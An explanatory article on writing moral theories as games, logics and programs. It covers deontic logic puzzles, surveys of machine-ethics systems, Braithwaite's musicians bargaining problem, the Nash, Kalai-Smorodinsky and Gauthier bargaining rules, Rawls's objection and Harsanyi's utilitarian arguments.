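# Moral theories written as games and programs, and whether their meaning survives

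## What does it mean to write a moral theory as a game or a program?

A moral theory is a general account of which acts are right, which are wrong, and why. Philosophers have mostly written such theories in ordinary prose. Since the 1950s, philosophers, economists and computer scientists have also rewritten them in forms with exact rules, such as games with numerical payoffs, axioms in a logic, computer programs, and rewards for machines that learn. This is called formalisation. It lets people compute the answer for a given case or prove that two principles conflict, which prose does not. It is harder to settle whether the result is still the same theory.

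Take the rule "keep your promises". Ann has promised to drive Ben to the airport, and that morning a friend offers her a concert ticket.

An economist might write the rule as a payoff. Suppose the concert is worth 5 to Ann, the drive is worth 3, and breaking a promise subtracts 4. The drive then wins by 3 to 1. But a good enough concert can now outweigh the promise, and one worth 8 would win by 4 to 3. The 4 could also represent either respect for a promise or fear of Ben's temper.

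A logician might write an axiom: for all people x and y and every act a, if x has promised y to do a, then x ought to do a. This leaves out the price, Ben's power to let Ann off, and any rule for whether a promise made under threat counts. It also doesn't explain why promising should bind anyone.

A programmer might write the duty to keep a promise as `if promised(task): do(task)`. This loses the "ought", because the machine either does the task or crashes, and neither is a wrong. If it has promised two tasks for nine o'clock, it does the one that comes first in the file, so the order of the code determines a moral priority. In *Machine Ethics*, Anderson and Anderson raise this worry about a care robot that promises to remind a woman when her favourite show is on. They doubt that such a system could decide correctly when the promise conflicts with a weightier duty.

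The main theories that people have tried to formalise would each explain Ann's duty differently. Utilitarianism, which goes back to Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill, holds that the right act is the one that produces the most total well-being, with everyone's counting equally. Ann should drive if that leaves people better off overall, once any damage to trust is counted. Utilitarianism is the best-known form of consequentialism, the family of theories on which whether an act is right depends only on how good its outcomes are.

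In the eighteenth century, Immanuel Kant looked instead at a person's maxim, the principle she acts on, usually stated as an act done in certain circumstances for a purpose. His universal law test permits only maxims that the agent could will as a law for everybody. If everyone broke promises whenever something better came up, nobody would accept a promise, so Ann could not make one and then break it. Kant stated his supreme principle in several ways, and *Formalizing Kantian Ethics* (2026) builds a logic for the universal law version because it is, according to the paper, the most formal.

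Social contract theory, from Thomas Hobbes to John Rawls, justifies rules by agreement. On this view, Ann must keep her promise because people choosing rules to live by, under suitable conditions, would all accept a rule that makes promises binding. Its theorists disagree mostly about which conditions are suitable.

### Games

In mathematics, a game has players, strategies and payoffs. A strategy is a plan of what a player will do in each situation the game can reach. A payoff is a number assigned to each player for each outcome. It normally stands for utility, a measure of preference that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern made rigorous in the 1940s.

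Their method derives the numbers from choices between gambles. Ann's best outcome, the concert, is given a utility of 1, and her worst, a traffic jam that makes her miss everything, a utility of 0. She then chooses between driving Ben for certain and a gamble that yields the concert with probability p and the traffic jam otherwise. If she is indifferent when p is 0.6, driving Ben has utility 0.6. If her preferences between gambles meet a few consistency conditions, she will always choose as if she were maximising expected utility, which is the sum of each outcome's utility multiplied by its probability.

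These numbers have two limits that matter for ethics. First, their zero and unit are arbitrary, as on a thermometer, so Ann's 0.6 and Ben's 0.6 are not comparable, and a utilitarian who wants to add them needs some other basis for converting between the two scales. Second, Ann's utility represents her preferences and need not measure her welfare, since she might prefer what is good for Ben or what would ruin her.

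A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one per player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own choice. The prisoner's dilemma is the standard example of an equilibrium that leaves every player worse off than another outcome would. Each cell below lists the row player's payoff first.

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Row cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Row defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

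If Column cooperates, Row gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If Column defects, Row gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Row does better by defecting in both cases, and so does Column. The only equilibrium is therefore mutual defection, where each gets 1, although both would prefer mutual cooperation, where each gets 3.

If the players promise each other to cooperate but the payoffs stay the same, the promise changes nothing. To give it force, the modeller has to subtract a penalty k from the payoff of anyone who breaks it. If k is above 2, cooperating is better whatever the other player does, so the dilemma disappears. If k is below 1, both players still defect. If k is 1.5, a player gains by defecting against a cooperator (3.5 against 3) but loses by defecting against a defector (minus 0.5 against 0). Leaving aside players who randomise, the game then has two equilibria, and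 in each of them exactly one player breaks the promise. What the rule "keep your promises" implies in the game therefore depends entirely on the value of k, which the rule doesn't specify.

### Logic and theorem provers

Deontic logic is logic with operators for obligation, permission and prohibition. The formula O(A) means "A is obligatory". A is forbidden if O(not A), and permitted if it is not forbidden. In the standard system, O(A) is true exactly when A holds in every ideal world, meaning every possible situation in which everybody meets every obligation.

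That is enough to show a problem in the promise axiom. Suppose Ann has promised Ben that she will be at the airport at nine (A) and promised Carla that she will be at the hospital at nine (B).

1. From the axiom and the promises, O(A) and O(B).
2. Ann cannot be in two places, so in any possible situation where A holds, B does not.
3. A holds in every ideal world, so B fails in every ideal world, which gives O(not B).
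4. The standard system assumes that nothing is both obligatory and forbidden. B is both.

In classical logic a contradiction implies every sentence, so this one implies that Ann ought to rob Ben. To avoid this conclusion, we must accept that the axiom needs exceptions, that some promises create no obligation, or that obligations can conflict and the assumption in step 4 is false. Moral philosophers have defended each of these positions, but no one had to choose among them while the rule was written in prose.

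Deontic logic also creates problems of its own. If Ann ought to post a letter, the standard system implies that she ought to post it or burn it, because in every world where she posts it, she either posts it or burns it. The Danish philosopher Alf Ross pointed this out in 1941. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020), a survey of programs that act on ethical theories, describes deontic logic as inherently suited to moral propositions. Ross's example is a reason to be cautious about that claim.

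A theorem prover is software that checks or finds proofs from stated axioms. Checking is easier because a person supplies the steps and the machine confirms that each one follows, whereas finding a proof requires searching for the steps. Either way, the guarantee is conditional. Tolmeijer and colleagues note that a proof that a system meets its specification presupposes that somebody has already written a correct specification.

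### When is a formal version a good one?

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap asked more generally what makes an exact concept a good replacement for a vague one. He called this kind of replacement explication, and his stock example was fish. Ordinary speakers once counted whales as fish. Zoologists adopted a different concept, which Carnap called *piscis*, roughly a cold-blooded aquatic vertebrate, and it excludes whales. *Explication as a Method of Conceptual Re-engineering* (Brun 2015) sets out Carnap's four criteria. The new concept must be similar enough to the old one to replace it where it matters, and it must be more exact. It should also be fruitful, meaning that people can use it to state many general laws or theorems. Simplicity matters least and mostly serves to break ties. All four are matters of degree, and Carnap did not think that any concept had a single correct replacement.

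Peter Strawson objected that to replace a concept is "to change the subject". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap*, Carnap replied that many philosophical problems come from the vagueness of ordinary language, and that a problem that disappears when stated exactly was never a real one. Brun takes a position between the two, arguing that how similar the new concept must be to the old one depends on its purpose. The botanist's "berry" includes aubergines and excludes strawberries, which suits botany but not cooking. But Brun grants Strawson's point wherever people want to understand the old concept itself, as they often do in ethics. Someone who wonders whether Kant was right about lying wants to know about Kant's view, so a replacement that drops Kant's argument will not help.

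Carnap dealt with single concepts, but moral theories consist of sentences and arguments, for which logicians have narrower criteria. Brun (2023), in *Logical Forms*, gives two tests of whether a formula correctly renders a sentence. First, the formula must be true in exactly the situations in which the sentence is true. Second, whenever a formalized argument containing the formula is valid, the original argument must be valid too.

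The basic connectives of logic cannot express "because", which is common in moral theories. For example, "p and q" fails the first test as a rendering of "Ann ought to drive Ben because she promised", where p is "Ann promised" and q is "Ann ought to drive Ben". Ann might have promised under threat, so that the promise does not bind her, but still ought to drive Ben because he needs a doctor. Then p and q are both true, but the original sentence is false. (Brun makes the same point with a sentence about ice cream.) Replacing "and" with "if" also fails.

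Brun also requires every formula to come with a correspondence scheme, a key that pairs each symbol with a phrase of ordinary language. Without the key, nobody can tell whether the formula is correct. Even a correct formula can be a bad translation. "Alf is a bachelor, so Alf is not a carrot" is a good inference, but it holds because of what "bachelor" means, not because of its logical form. Since being a bachelor already rules out being a carrot, a translator can render the premise as "Alf is a bachelor and not a carrot" and still pass the truth test. The conclusion then follows trivially, because the translator has added it to the premise. Someone could do the same in ethics by defining murder as wrongful killing and then proving that murder is wrong.

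To block such cases, Brun looks to further requirements, such as a systematic procedure for arriving at formulas. Jaroslav Peregrin and Vladimír Svoboda, in *Criteria for logical formalization* (2013), would drop the truth test and judge a formula by the inferences it takes part in. Reinmuth, in *Holistic Inferential Criteria of Adequate Formalization*, objects that the criteria in both approaches are still defined for one formula at a time, and so allow trivial proofs that two sentences are equivalent. Logicians have not agreed on a full list of criteria.

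### Four checks

For moral theories, the useful part of all this comes to four questions about a formal version.

- Verdicts: does it require, permit and forbid the same acts as the original?
- Reasons: do the same things make those acts right or wrong?
- Inputs: what must a person describe or decide before it can give a verdict, and is there moral judgement hidden in that work?
- Authority: does it keep the original's claim that an agent ought to follow it?

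A formal version of a moral theory is faithful if it keeps the theory's verdicts, reasons and authority without hiding moral judgement in its inputs. The check on verdicts is based on Carnap's similarity requirement and Brun's truth test. The check on reasons is based on the trouble with "because". The inputs need checking because the correspondence scheme can build in a conclusion. Authority has no counterpart in Carnap or Brun, since the concept of a fish, unlike a moral theory, doesn't require anyone to act.

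A recent program shows how these differ. *Formalizing the Moral Evaluation of Speech Acts* (Icard, Bourgne and colleagues, 2026) codes several moral theories in a logic programming language and runs them on a version of Sartre's story *The Wall*. Pablo, a prisoner in the Spanish Civil War, faces interrogators who want to find and kill his comrade Ramon. Pablo believes Ramon is at his family's house, but he lies twice, saying first that Ramon is in Madrid and then that he is in the cemetery. By bad luck, Ramon is in the cemetery, and he dies.

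The Kantian part of the program forbids both lies, as Kant did in the case of lying to a murderer, under a rule that any dishonest assertion violates a maxim. The code doesn't test whether lying could be a universal law. The programmers entered "do not lie" as given, and a believer who avoids lies because God forbids them could use the same line unchanged. The program therefore reproduces Kant's verdict without his reason for it. When Icard and colleagues add a second maxim, against enabling a killing, the program departs even from the verdict, because it forbids truthful answers as well as lies. Kant would hardly have accepted that, since he told his critic Benjamin Constant that truthfulness admits no exception.

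The consequentialist part adds up the utilities of events, with a killing at −4 and a harm at −3. These parameters build in the substantial moral judgement that two harms are worse than one killing.

Constant held that people owe the truth only to those with a right to it. The program has two versions of his view. The first excuses a lie when the listener is a murderer, and the second excuses it when honesty would turn out worse. Both versions permit both of Pablo's lies. Icard and colleagues then replace the interrogators with a good friend who has a private motive to kill Ramon but is not labeled "murderer" in the program's list of facts. The first version now forbids the lie, while the second still permits it. The first version forbids it only because the friend lacks the label, and it is not obvious that Constant would have forbidden it.

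Jeremy, an early program named after Bentham, by contrast computes the theory's own reason directly but leaves the difficult judgments to the user. Anderson and Anderson (2011), in *A Prima Facie Duty Approach to Machine Ethics*, recall choosing hedonistic act utilitarianism for this first system, a theory on which the right act is the one with the greatest balance of pleasure over displeasure. According to *Computational Machine Ethics* (Zhong, Song and colleagues, 2025), the user enters who would be affected by each possible act, roughly how much pleasure or displeasure each person would get, and how likely that is. The program then returns the act with the highest net total. Suppose Ann enters Ben's pleasure at the drive as 2 with likelihood 0.8 and her own boredom as minus 1 with likelihood 0.5, for a total of 1.1. For the concert she enters her own pleasure as 2 at 0.8 and Ben's distress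 as minus 1 at 0.8, for a total of 0.8, so the program selects the drive. If she lowers the likelihood of Ben's distress to 0.4, the concert scores 1.2 and the program selects it instead. The result also depends on her decision to count only Ben and herself.

Formal versions fail the check for authority more easily than any other. The check is fair, even though a copy of Kant's *Groundwork* has no power over its reader either, because Kant argued as part of his theory that the moral law binds people whether or not they care about it. In the game with a penalty k, a player who feels no penalty has no reason to keep a promise, but the original rule still applies to that player.

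### Why formalise at all?

One motive is to find hidden assumptions. A person can teach a child "never lie" in two words, but *Philosophy-informed Machine Learning* (2025) points out that anyone who codes the rule must decide what counts as deception and whether any context allows an exception. Another motive is to check consistency. The clash between Ann's two promises took four lines to derive, and a theorem prover can search for such clashes among more axioms than a person could survey. A third is to build machines that act on a theory. Tolmeijer and colleagues find that people in the field give both practical and theoretical reasons: some want to prevent harm from autonomous systems, and others expect to understand ethical theory better by implementing it.

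These aims call for different standards. The builder of a care robot may need only the right verdicts in the few dozen situations the robot will meet. A philosopher who wants to learn about Kant from a program also needs the reasons behind the verdicts, because a program with "do not lie" typed in can only return what its author already believed.

### What people have built

Tolmeijer and colleagues collected 49 papers describing 48 such systems and sorted them by theory. They use "deontological" for theories built on rules or duties, such as Kant's. Virtue ethics judges acts by the character they display, and particularism is the view that general principles cannot settle cases. The last column gives the number of entries in their classification that follow only one theory.

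| Theory | What the machine examines | How it decides | Typical difficulty | Entries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deontological | The act, with mental states and consequences | Fit with rules or duties | Rules conflict or are imprecise | 15 |
| Consequentialist | Consequences | Highest utility | Measuring and adding up utility | 9 |
| Particularist | The whole situation | Fit with precedents and rules of thumb | Each case needs its own assessment | 2 |
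| Virtue ethics | Properties of the agent | Whether the act shows a virtue | Virtues conflict and are hard to make concrete | 0 |

Another twelve entries combine theories, most often by applying rules first and using utility as a fallback. Four offer a framework in which the user picks the theory. Two philosophers and a computer scientist sorted the entries by ethical theory, and after several rounds they still could not agree on four papers. Their disagreement is understandable. Tolmeijer and colleagues observe that a program for rule utilitarianism, which follows whichever rules maximise well-being in the long run, can look much like a Kantian one, possibly with the same rules. The two theories differ in what makes the rules binding, which may not appear in the code.

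Zhong and colleagues survey work up to 2025 but do not claim to cover all of it. Of the systems they list, 25 are based on logic, six learn from rewards, five compute utilities from a fixed scheme and four learn from labelled examples. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) argues that methods which put a number on each outcome tend to fit a consequentialist view of rightness, so choosing a technique can mean adopting part of a moral theory. Zhong and colleagues list four attempts at Kant's categorical imperative, his name for that supreme principle. They also call consequentialism perhaps the most popular approach in the field. This seems at odds with the 15 to 9 count in the earlier survey, but the two surveys cover different papers and define their categories differently.

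Tolmeijer and colleagues found no system that rests on virtue ethics alone, but Zhong and colleagues list seven works, the earliest from 2017, that draw on it in some way. The programs have little in common except the label. One imitates the conduct of a human expert whom its builders treat as a moral exemplar. Another ranks values so that selfish choices count as unethical and altruistic ones as ethical. A third gives a self-driving vehicle a "character" fixed by its social role, so that an ambulance with a dying patient may run a red light. Tolmeijer and colleagues classed this third program among the frameworks that let the user choose the theory. At most one of the three, and perhaps none, can be close to what Aristotle meant.

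Neither survey has a category for social contract theory. Its formal versions came mostly from economists and philosophers who started from bargaining problems and weren't trying to program machines.

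## Can game theory calculate a fair share?

Social contract theorists ask what terms people would accept. Game theorists ask the same about players with numerical payoffs. A bargaining problem consists of the outcomes the players could reach together and what each player gets if they fail to agree. In his 1954 inaugural lecture at Cambridge, published as *Theory of Games as a Tool for the Moral Philosopher* (1955), Richard Braithwaite used this approach to arbitrate between two noisy neighbours. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics* (2021), he was the first professional philosopher to apply game theory formally to a problem in ethics, and he guessed that it might transform moral philosophy as statistics had transformed the social sciences.

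Luke plays classical piano and Matthew plays jazz trumpet. They live in adjoining flats, hear each other through the wall, and have only the hour from nine to ten free for music. Neither can move out, and the law lets each make as much noise as he likes. How should they divide the evenings to get the most satisfaction compatible with a fair distribution? (Accounts differ on who plays what. The Spectator's *The Calculus of Happiness* (1955), an early review, gives Luke the trumpet, but in the lecture he is the pianist. The difference matters because the trumpeter ends up with more evenings.)

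Braithwaite stated the two men's preferences as ratios. The game theorists Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa later converted these ratios into ordinary utilities, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Game Theory and Ethics* explain. The table gives the utilities as whole numbers and then on a scale from 0 (worst) to 1 (best).

| Evening | Luke | Matthew | Luke, 0 to 1 | Matthew, 0 to 1 |
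| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both play | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1/9 |
| Luke plays alone | 7 | 3 | 1 | 2/9 |
| Matthew plays alone | 4 | 10 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Neither plays | 2 | 1 | 1/6 | 0 |

The two scales contain the same information. On both, Luke is indifferent between listening to Matthew and a coin toss between playing alone and both men playing at once. Both men prefer an evening when either one plays alone to an evening when both play or neither does. A sensible agreement therefore includes only solo evenings, and the dispute is about how many each man gets.

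### How Braithwaite reached 17 evenings against 26

Braithwaite first needed a common unit, since utilities for different people have no shared scale. He built one from two strategies for each player. A player's prudential strategy gives him the highest average payoff he can guarantee, whatever the other does. Luke's is to play on a random quarter of evenings, which guarantees him 3.25. Matthew's is to play on a random fifth, which guarantees him 2.80. A player's counter-prudential strategy limits the other man to his guaranteed minimum. Luke does this by playing on nine evenings in ten, and Matthew by playing on five in eight.

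If Luke switches from his prudential to his counter-prudential strategy while Matthew stays prudential, Luke's average rises from 3.25 to 5.46, a gain of 2.21. If Matthew makes the same switch against a prudential Luke, he gains about 2.76. Braithwaite assumed that these two gains are equally large. Their ratio is 4 to 5, so he divided Luke's numbers by 4 and Matthew's by 5.

With a common unit, he could measure Luke's lead over Matthew in each outcome. The lead is 1.15 when Luke plays alone, 0.3 when neither plays, −0.15 when both play and −1 when Matthew plays alone. Whatever the other man does, Luke raises the lead by playing and Matthew lowers it by playing. If the men competed over this lead, both would therefore play, and Luke would be behind by 0.15.

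Braithwaite kept that lead fixed at −0.15 and moved the men to solo evenings, which are better for both. If Luke plays alone on a fraction t of evenings and Matthew on the rest, Luke's average lead is 1.15t − (1 − t), or 2.15t − 1. This equals −0.15 when t = 0.85/2.15 = 17/43. The usually reported split of 17 evenings for the pianist and 26 for the trumpeter, out of every 43, is therefore correct.

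In the lecture, Braithwaite reached this answer by geometry, using what he saw as a formal analogy between the neighbours' situation and a parabola. The philosopher Patrick Suppes admired the book but thought this was its weak point. He doubted that two bachelors in a dispute would accept a ruling because a curve was symmetrical, and he wanted the unit to follow from simpler principles that did not already assume it.

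A simpler calculation gives the same ratio. The two outcomes in which only one man plays are worth 5.5 to Luke on average, and the other two are worth 1.5, a difference of 4. For Matthew the averages are 6.5 and 1.5, a difference of 5. Dividing Luke's values by 4 and Matthew's by 5 makes the differences equal. Braithwaite's choice of unit therefore amounts to assuming that having exactly one instrument playing, instead of noise or silence, matters equally to both men. Luke and Matthew could at least argue about that assumption, but we can't infer it from their preferences between gambles, and it would be false if music were Matthew's whole life and only a pastime for Luke.

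Someone could just as well assume that the distance from worst to best outcome is the same for both men, as the 0-to-1 scale suggests. The same method then gives Luke 7 evenings in 23, or 30 per cent instead of 40. Utilitarians, who have worked on the problem longer, also face the question of whether anyone can justify such comparisons between people.

The method also depends heavily on what the men report. The reviewer in The Spectator doubted that they could supply the data, because they cannot predict their own whims. They also have a reason to lie. Suppose Luke claims to prefer noise to silence, which swaps his 1 and his 2. The unit stays the same, but Luke now appears to be ahead by 0.1 when both play, and the method gives him 22 evenings out of 43. He gains five evenings by lying about two outcomes that never occur under the agreement, so Matthew will never discover the lie.

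### Nash's rule and its rival

In 1950 the mathematician John Nash had proposed a rule that needs no common unit. If a player gets d without an agreement and u under a proposed agreement, his gain is u − d. Nash's solution is the outcome with the largest product of the two players' gains, (u₁ − d₁)(u₂ − d₂). Doubling all of Luke's numbers doubles every product, so the same outcome still has the largest one.

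Nash proved that only this rule meets four conditions:

- No other available outcome is better for one player without being worse for another (Pareto optimality).
- If the problem looks the same from both sides, the players get the same.
- Changing the zero or the unit of a player's utility makes no difference.
- Removing options that the players would not have chosen makes no difference (independence of irrelevant alternatives).

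In 1975 Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky kept the first three conditions and replaced the last. Their rule gives each player the same fraction of the distance between what he gets without an agreement and the best he could get with one.

Ann and Ben are planning a holiday. If they can't agree, they stay at home and each get 0. They can choose one of three trips or draw lots between trips.

| Trip | Ann | Ben |
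| --- | --- | --- |
| Beach | 100 | 0 |
| City | 75 | 75 |
| Mountains | 0 | 100 |

Both rules select the city. Then Ben learns of good climbing near the beach, which raises his utility for that trip from 0 to 70. The product of their utilities is now 100 × 70 = 7,000 for the beach and 75 × 75 = 5,625 for the city, so under Nash's rule they go to the beach. Ben's utility falls from 75 to 70 because a trip he disliked got better for him. Under the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule they draw lots, with a 10 in 13 chance of the beach and a 3 in 13 chance of the mountains, which gives each an expected utility of about 77.

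The rules differ on individual monotonicity, which requires that a person not end up with less when new possibilities are all in that person's favour. This is a moral claim, and an attractive one, since Ben would have a real grievance at the beach. Nash's rule still gives Ben less, because Ann gains a third while he loses only a fifteenth.

But the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule gives Ben a different grievance. Suppose he and Ann can divide 100 points of utility in any way they like. Both rules give them 50 each. Now somebody caps Ben's share at 50. Nash's rule still picks the equal split. But Ann's best possible result is now twice Ben's, so the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule gives her about 67 and him about 33. Ben loses a third of his share because the cap removed outcomes that neither rule would have given him. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule makes each person's share depend on the most that person could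 have received, and it is not obvious why a fair arbiter should do the same.

A rule of equal gains, like Braithwaite's, avoids both grievances but requires a common unit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the situation to Kenneth Arrow's theorem about voting, in which no procedure satisfies every reasonable condition. According to the encyclopedia, choosing a bargaining rule commits a theorist to moral judgements that game theory helps to identify.

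For the musicians the choice makes a large difference. If no agreement means that both play, Luke's gain is 3 + 3t and Matthew's is 8 − 7t. Their product is largest when t is 1/14, so under Nash's rule Luke plays one evening in fourteen. The reason is that Luke quite enjoys listening to Matthew. He has already gained a good deal before he touches the piano, and the rule in effect charges him for being easy to please. Under the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, (3 + 3t)/6 must equal (8 − 7t)/8, which gives Luke 4 evenings in 11. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's notes print the shares as 4/14 and 7/14, which do not add up to 1.)

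### Gauthier's bargain

Braithwaite arbitrated a single dispute, whereas the Canadian philosopher David Gauthier tried to derive all of morality from bargaining in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). An earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics* divides his theory into four parts: an account of practical reason, the principles that rational people would agree to, an argument that they would keep the agreement, and an argument that the resulting principles are moral.

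The principle they would agree to, according to Gauthier, is minimax relative concession. Each person begins by claiming the best they could get from cooperating and then gives ground. Their relative concession is

(best − settlement) / (best − starting point).

A bargainer's relative concession is 0 if they get everything they claimed and 1 if they gain nothing. The bargainers choose the outcome that makes the largest relative concession as small as possible. Gauthier argued that whoever has to make the largest concession has the strongest ground for refusing, so rational people will settle where that ground is weakest.

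If the starting point is both men playing, Luke's 4 evenings in 11 give him an average of 5.09, so he concedes (7 − 5.09)/6, or about 32 per cent. Matthew averages 7.45 and concedes (10 − 7.45)/8, the same share. The two match because a person's relative concession is 1 minus their relative gain, and with two people Gauthier's rule and the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule always agree.

With three or more people, equal relative gains and Gauthier's rule can give different results. Suppose Ann and Ben are splitting a cake, and each gets half of what they claimed, while Carla wants to take a walk that bothers nobody. Strictly equal relative gains would require Carla to turn back halfway, but under Gauthier's rule she can finish her walk, because finishing it doesn't increase anyone's concession.

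Gauthier also restricted the starting point for bargaining. His version of John Locke's proviso forbids people to better themselves through interaction that worsens the position of others, and nobody may count gains made that way as part of their starting position. He gave the example of a society of masters and slaves. If they bargained from their present positions, the slaves might agree to keep serving in return for an end to the beatings. But once the beatings stopped, the former slaves would have no reason to keep serving. Gauthier concluded that rational people will keep a bargain only if coercion did not set its starting point.

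In the 1990s Gauthier gave up his claim that rational bargainers would settle on minimax relative concession and leaned towards Nash's solution. By 2013 he was defending his own rule again under the name maximin proportionate gain, which makes the smallest relative gain as large as possible. Changing from Gauthier's rule to Nash's could give Luke 1 evening in 14 instead of 4 in 11. Gauthier's difficulty in settling which rule rational people would choose makes it hard to believe that rationality alone is enough to determine one.

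### Does a stronger threat deserve a larger share?

If both men report their preferences honestly, every division discussed so far gives Matthew more evenings than Luke, and Braithwaite openly gave the reason. Matthew would rather have both instruments playing at once than silence, while Luke would rather have silence. Matthew therefore has less to fear if talks break down, which game theorists call a threat advantage.

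The table shows how much this matters by giving Luke's share of the evenings under each rule, first when disagreement results in noise and then when it results in silence.

| Rule | Disagreement means both play | Disagreement means neither plays |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Equal gains, Braithwaite's unit | 17/43 (40%) | 26/43 (60%) |
| Equal gains, 0-to-1 scale | 7/23 (30%) | 12/23 (52%) |
| Nash | 1/14 (7%) | 13/42 (31%) |
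| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 4/11 (36%) | 27/62 (44%) |

With Braithwaite's unit, the two men's shares swap exactly. Matthew's extra share comes entirely from the assumption that a failure to agree means noise.

John Rawls objected to this in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), where he discussed the musicians in a footnote. He held that dividing things according to threat advantage is not a conception of justice, and that bargaining theory lacks a morally acceptable starting point. Rawls gave his reason in a later book, which Otsuka (2025) quotes in *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle*. He argued that a fair agreement between free and equal people has to remove the bargaining advantages that build up in any society over time, because accidents of history should not shape the principles people will live by from now on.

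One reply is that Braithwaite was trying to describe more than justice. Lucas (1959), in *Moralists and Gamesmen*, describes the lecture as a reconstruction of the concept "sensible-prudent-and-fair", and a prudent Matthew does not give away a strong position. A more ambitious defence starts from the idea that morality exists to benefit everyone who takes part in it. On that view, moral rules must reflect bargaining power, because otherwise the powerful would do better without them.

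The musicians are a bad example for this defence. If Luke played on all 43 evenings, Matthew would get 3 each time, which is still more than the 2 he gets when both play. Every possible division of solo evenings leaves both men better off than if they played at the same time, so mutual benefit cannot be what entitles Matthew to 26 of them. Matthew also would not want to carry out his threat, because joining in when Luke is already playing lowers his own payoff from 3 to 2. Luke would lose more by joining in on Matthew, dropping from 4 to 1, and Matthew's position rests entirely on that difference. The difference may well predict how two stubborn men would settle, but it shows only that the noise bothers Matthew less, which is not a reason to call the settlement fair.

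Braithwaite's defenders can argue more narrowly that his method is fair for bargains inside a just society. Rawls was writing about the principles that govern a whole society, and people in a just society still bargain all the time. A union may threaten to strike, and few people think the resulting wage is unjust for that reason alone. But the fairness of a bargain depends on the rules around it. In Braithwaite's story, the law lets each man make as much noise as he likes. If their leases required a neighbour's consent for music, disagreement would mean silence, and Braithwaite's own method would give Luke the 26 evenings. The calculation takes the men's rights as an input, so it can't be used to judge whether those rights are fair.

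Gauthier's theory does better, because his proviso is meant to exclude threats of this kind. Matthew may not use his trumpet merely as a weapon. But it is less clear what starting point should replace the threat. Gauthier compared a person's position with what it would have been in the other's absence. Without Matthew next door, Luke could play undisturbed every evening, which is presumably worth 7 to him, and without Luke, Matthew would have his 10. No agreement can give both men that much, so there is no gain to divide. Silence is a possible substitute, and Gauthier's rule would then give Luke 27 evenings in 62, but the proviso doesn't select it.

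Lucas raises a different difficulty, about precision. Aristotle said only that in a just distribution nobody has more or less than they should. Braithwaite used a numerical scale so that he could ask "Exactly how much is a fair share?" The eight answers in the table run from 7 to 60 per cent. Each is exact, but choosing among them takes the kind of judgement that Aristotle left imprecise. Suppes still defended the attempt. He thought that looking for an arbitration rule in Luke and Matthew's ordinary talk was as foolish as trying to derive the theory of probability from the conversation of gamblers. The comparison is only partly apt, because a gambler who ignores the theory of probability tends to lose money, while an arbiter who picks the wrong bargaining rule suffers no similar loss.

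Rawls's objection also covers more than Gauthier's proviso does. The passage Otsuka quotes lists native endowments, along with wealth and political power, among the advantages that should not count. Gauthier excluded what people gain by making others worse off, but he let them bargain with their talents and accepted that those with nothing to offer fall outside a morality of mutual benefit. Rawls's remedy was to have people choose principles without knowing which advantages they hold, so that nobody can use those advantages to bargain.

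## Do formal models of impartial choice capture utilitarianism and Rawls?

Eighteen years before Rawls's *A Theory of Justice*, the economist John Harsanyi had also defined the moral point of view as that of someone who doesn't know their own place in society, but he concluded that it leads to utilitarianism. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, points out that Bentham told his readers to add up the effects on each person without saying why, and that Mill barely stated the claim. Adding needs a defence because a theory could instead give extra weight to benefits for people who are badly off, as prioritarians do. Harsanyi offered two arguments for adding.

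### Harsanyi's two arguments

Harsanyi's impartial observer argument (1953) imagines someone who ranks ways of organising a society while having an equal chance of being each person in it. Its three main premises are that the morally right ranking is the one this observer would prefer, that the observer obeys the axioms of expected utility, and that when he imagines being someone, he adopts that person's own preferences. In a society of n people, he has a 1/n chance of being each of them, so his expected utility is the average of everyone's utility. If the population is fixed, the society with the highest average also has the highest total.

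The observer must also compare being Ann in a small flat with being Ben in a large one, and neither Ann's preferences nor Ben's contain that comparison. Harsanyi thought people make such comparisons all the time by imagining themselves with another person's circumstances and tastes. But two observers may imagine differently, and they would then maximise different sums.

The aggregation theorem (1955) does without the imagined observer. It concerns gambles over outcomes and has three conditions:

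- Each person's ranking of gambles obeys the axioms of expected utility.
- The overall, or social, ranking obeys them too.
- If one gamble is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it is better overall (the Pareto condition).

The social ranking therefore maximises a weighted sum, a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ, where each u is one person's utility and each weight a is positive.

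A case with two people shows why. Ann and Ben each have a utility of 1 with a garden and 0 without. Social utility is 0 if neither has a garden, 3 if only Ann has one and 2 if only Ben has one. We can find what it must be if both have one by comparing two gambles.

1. A coin toss decides which of them gets a garden. Each has an expected utility of ½, and expected social utility is ½ × 3 + ½ × 2 = 2.5.
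2. A coin toss decides whether both get a garden or neither does. Each again has an expected utility of ½, and expected social utility is half the value of two gardens.

The gambles are equally good for Ann and equally good for Ben, so by the Pareto condition they are equally good overall. Two gardens must therefore be worth 5, which is 3 + 2. By the same reasoning, applied to every mixture of outcomes, overall value must be a weighted sum.

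People who care about equality may prefer the second gamble, because it never leaves one neighbour with a garden and the other without, and so reject the Pareto condition for gambles. The economist Peter Diamond instead objected to the condition that the social ranking follow expected utility theory. If there is only one garden, and giving it to Ann is as good as giving it to Ben, the theory implies that tossing a coin for it is no better than handing it to Ann, but many people think the coin toss is fairer.

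### What do the numbers measure?

Utilitarians want to add up welfare. Amartya Sen objected that Harsanyi's theorem instead adds up numbers that represent preferences between gambles, and that its premises, even if all true, don't imply that these numbers measure welfare.

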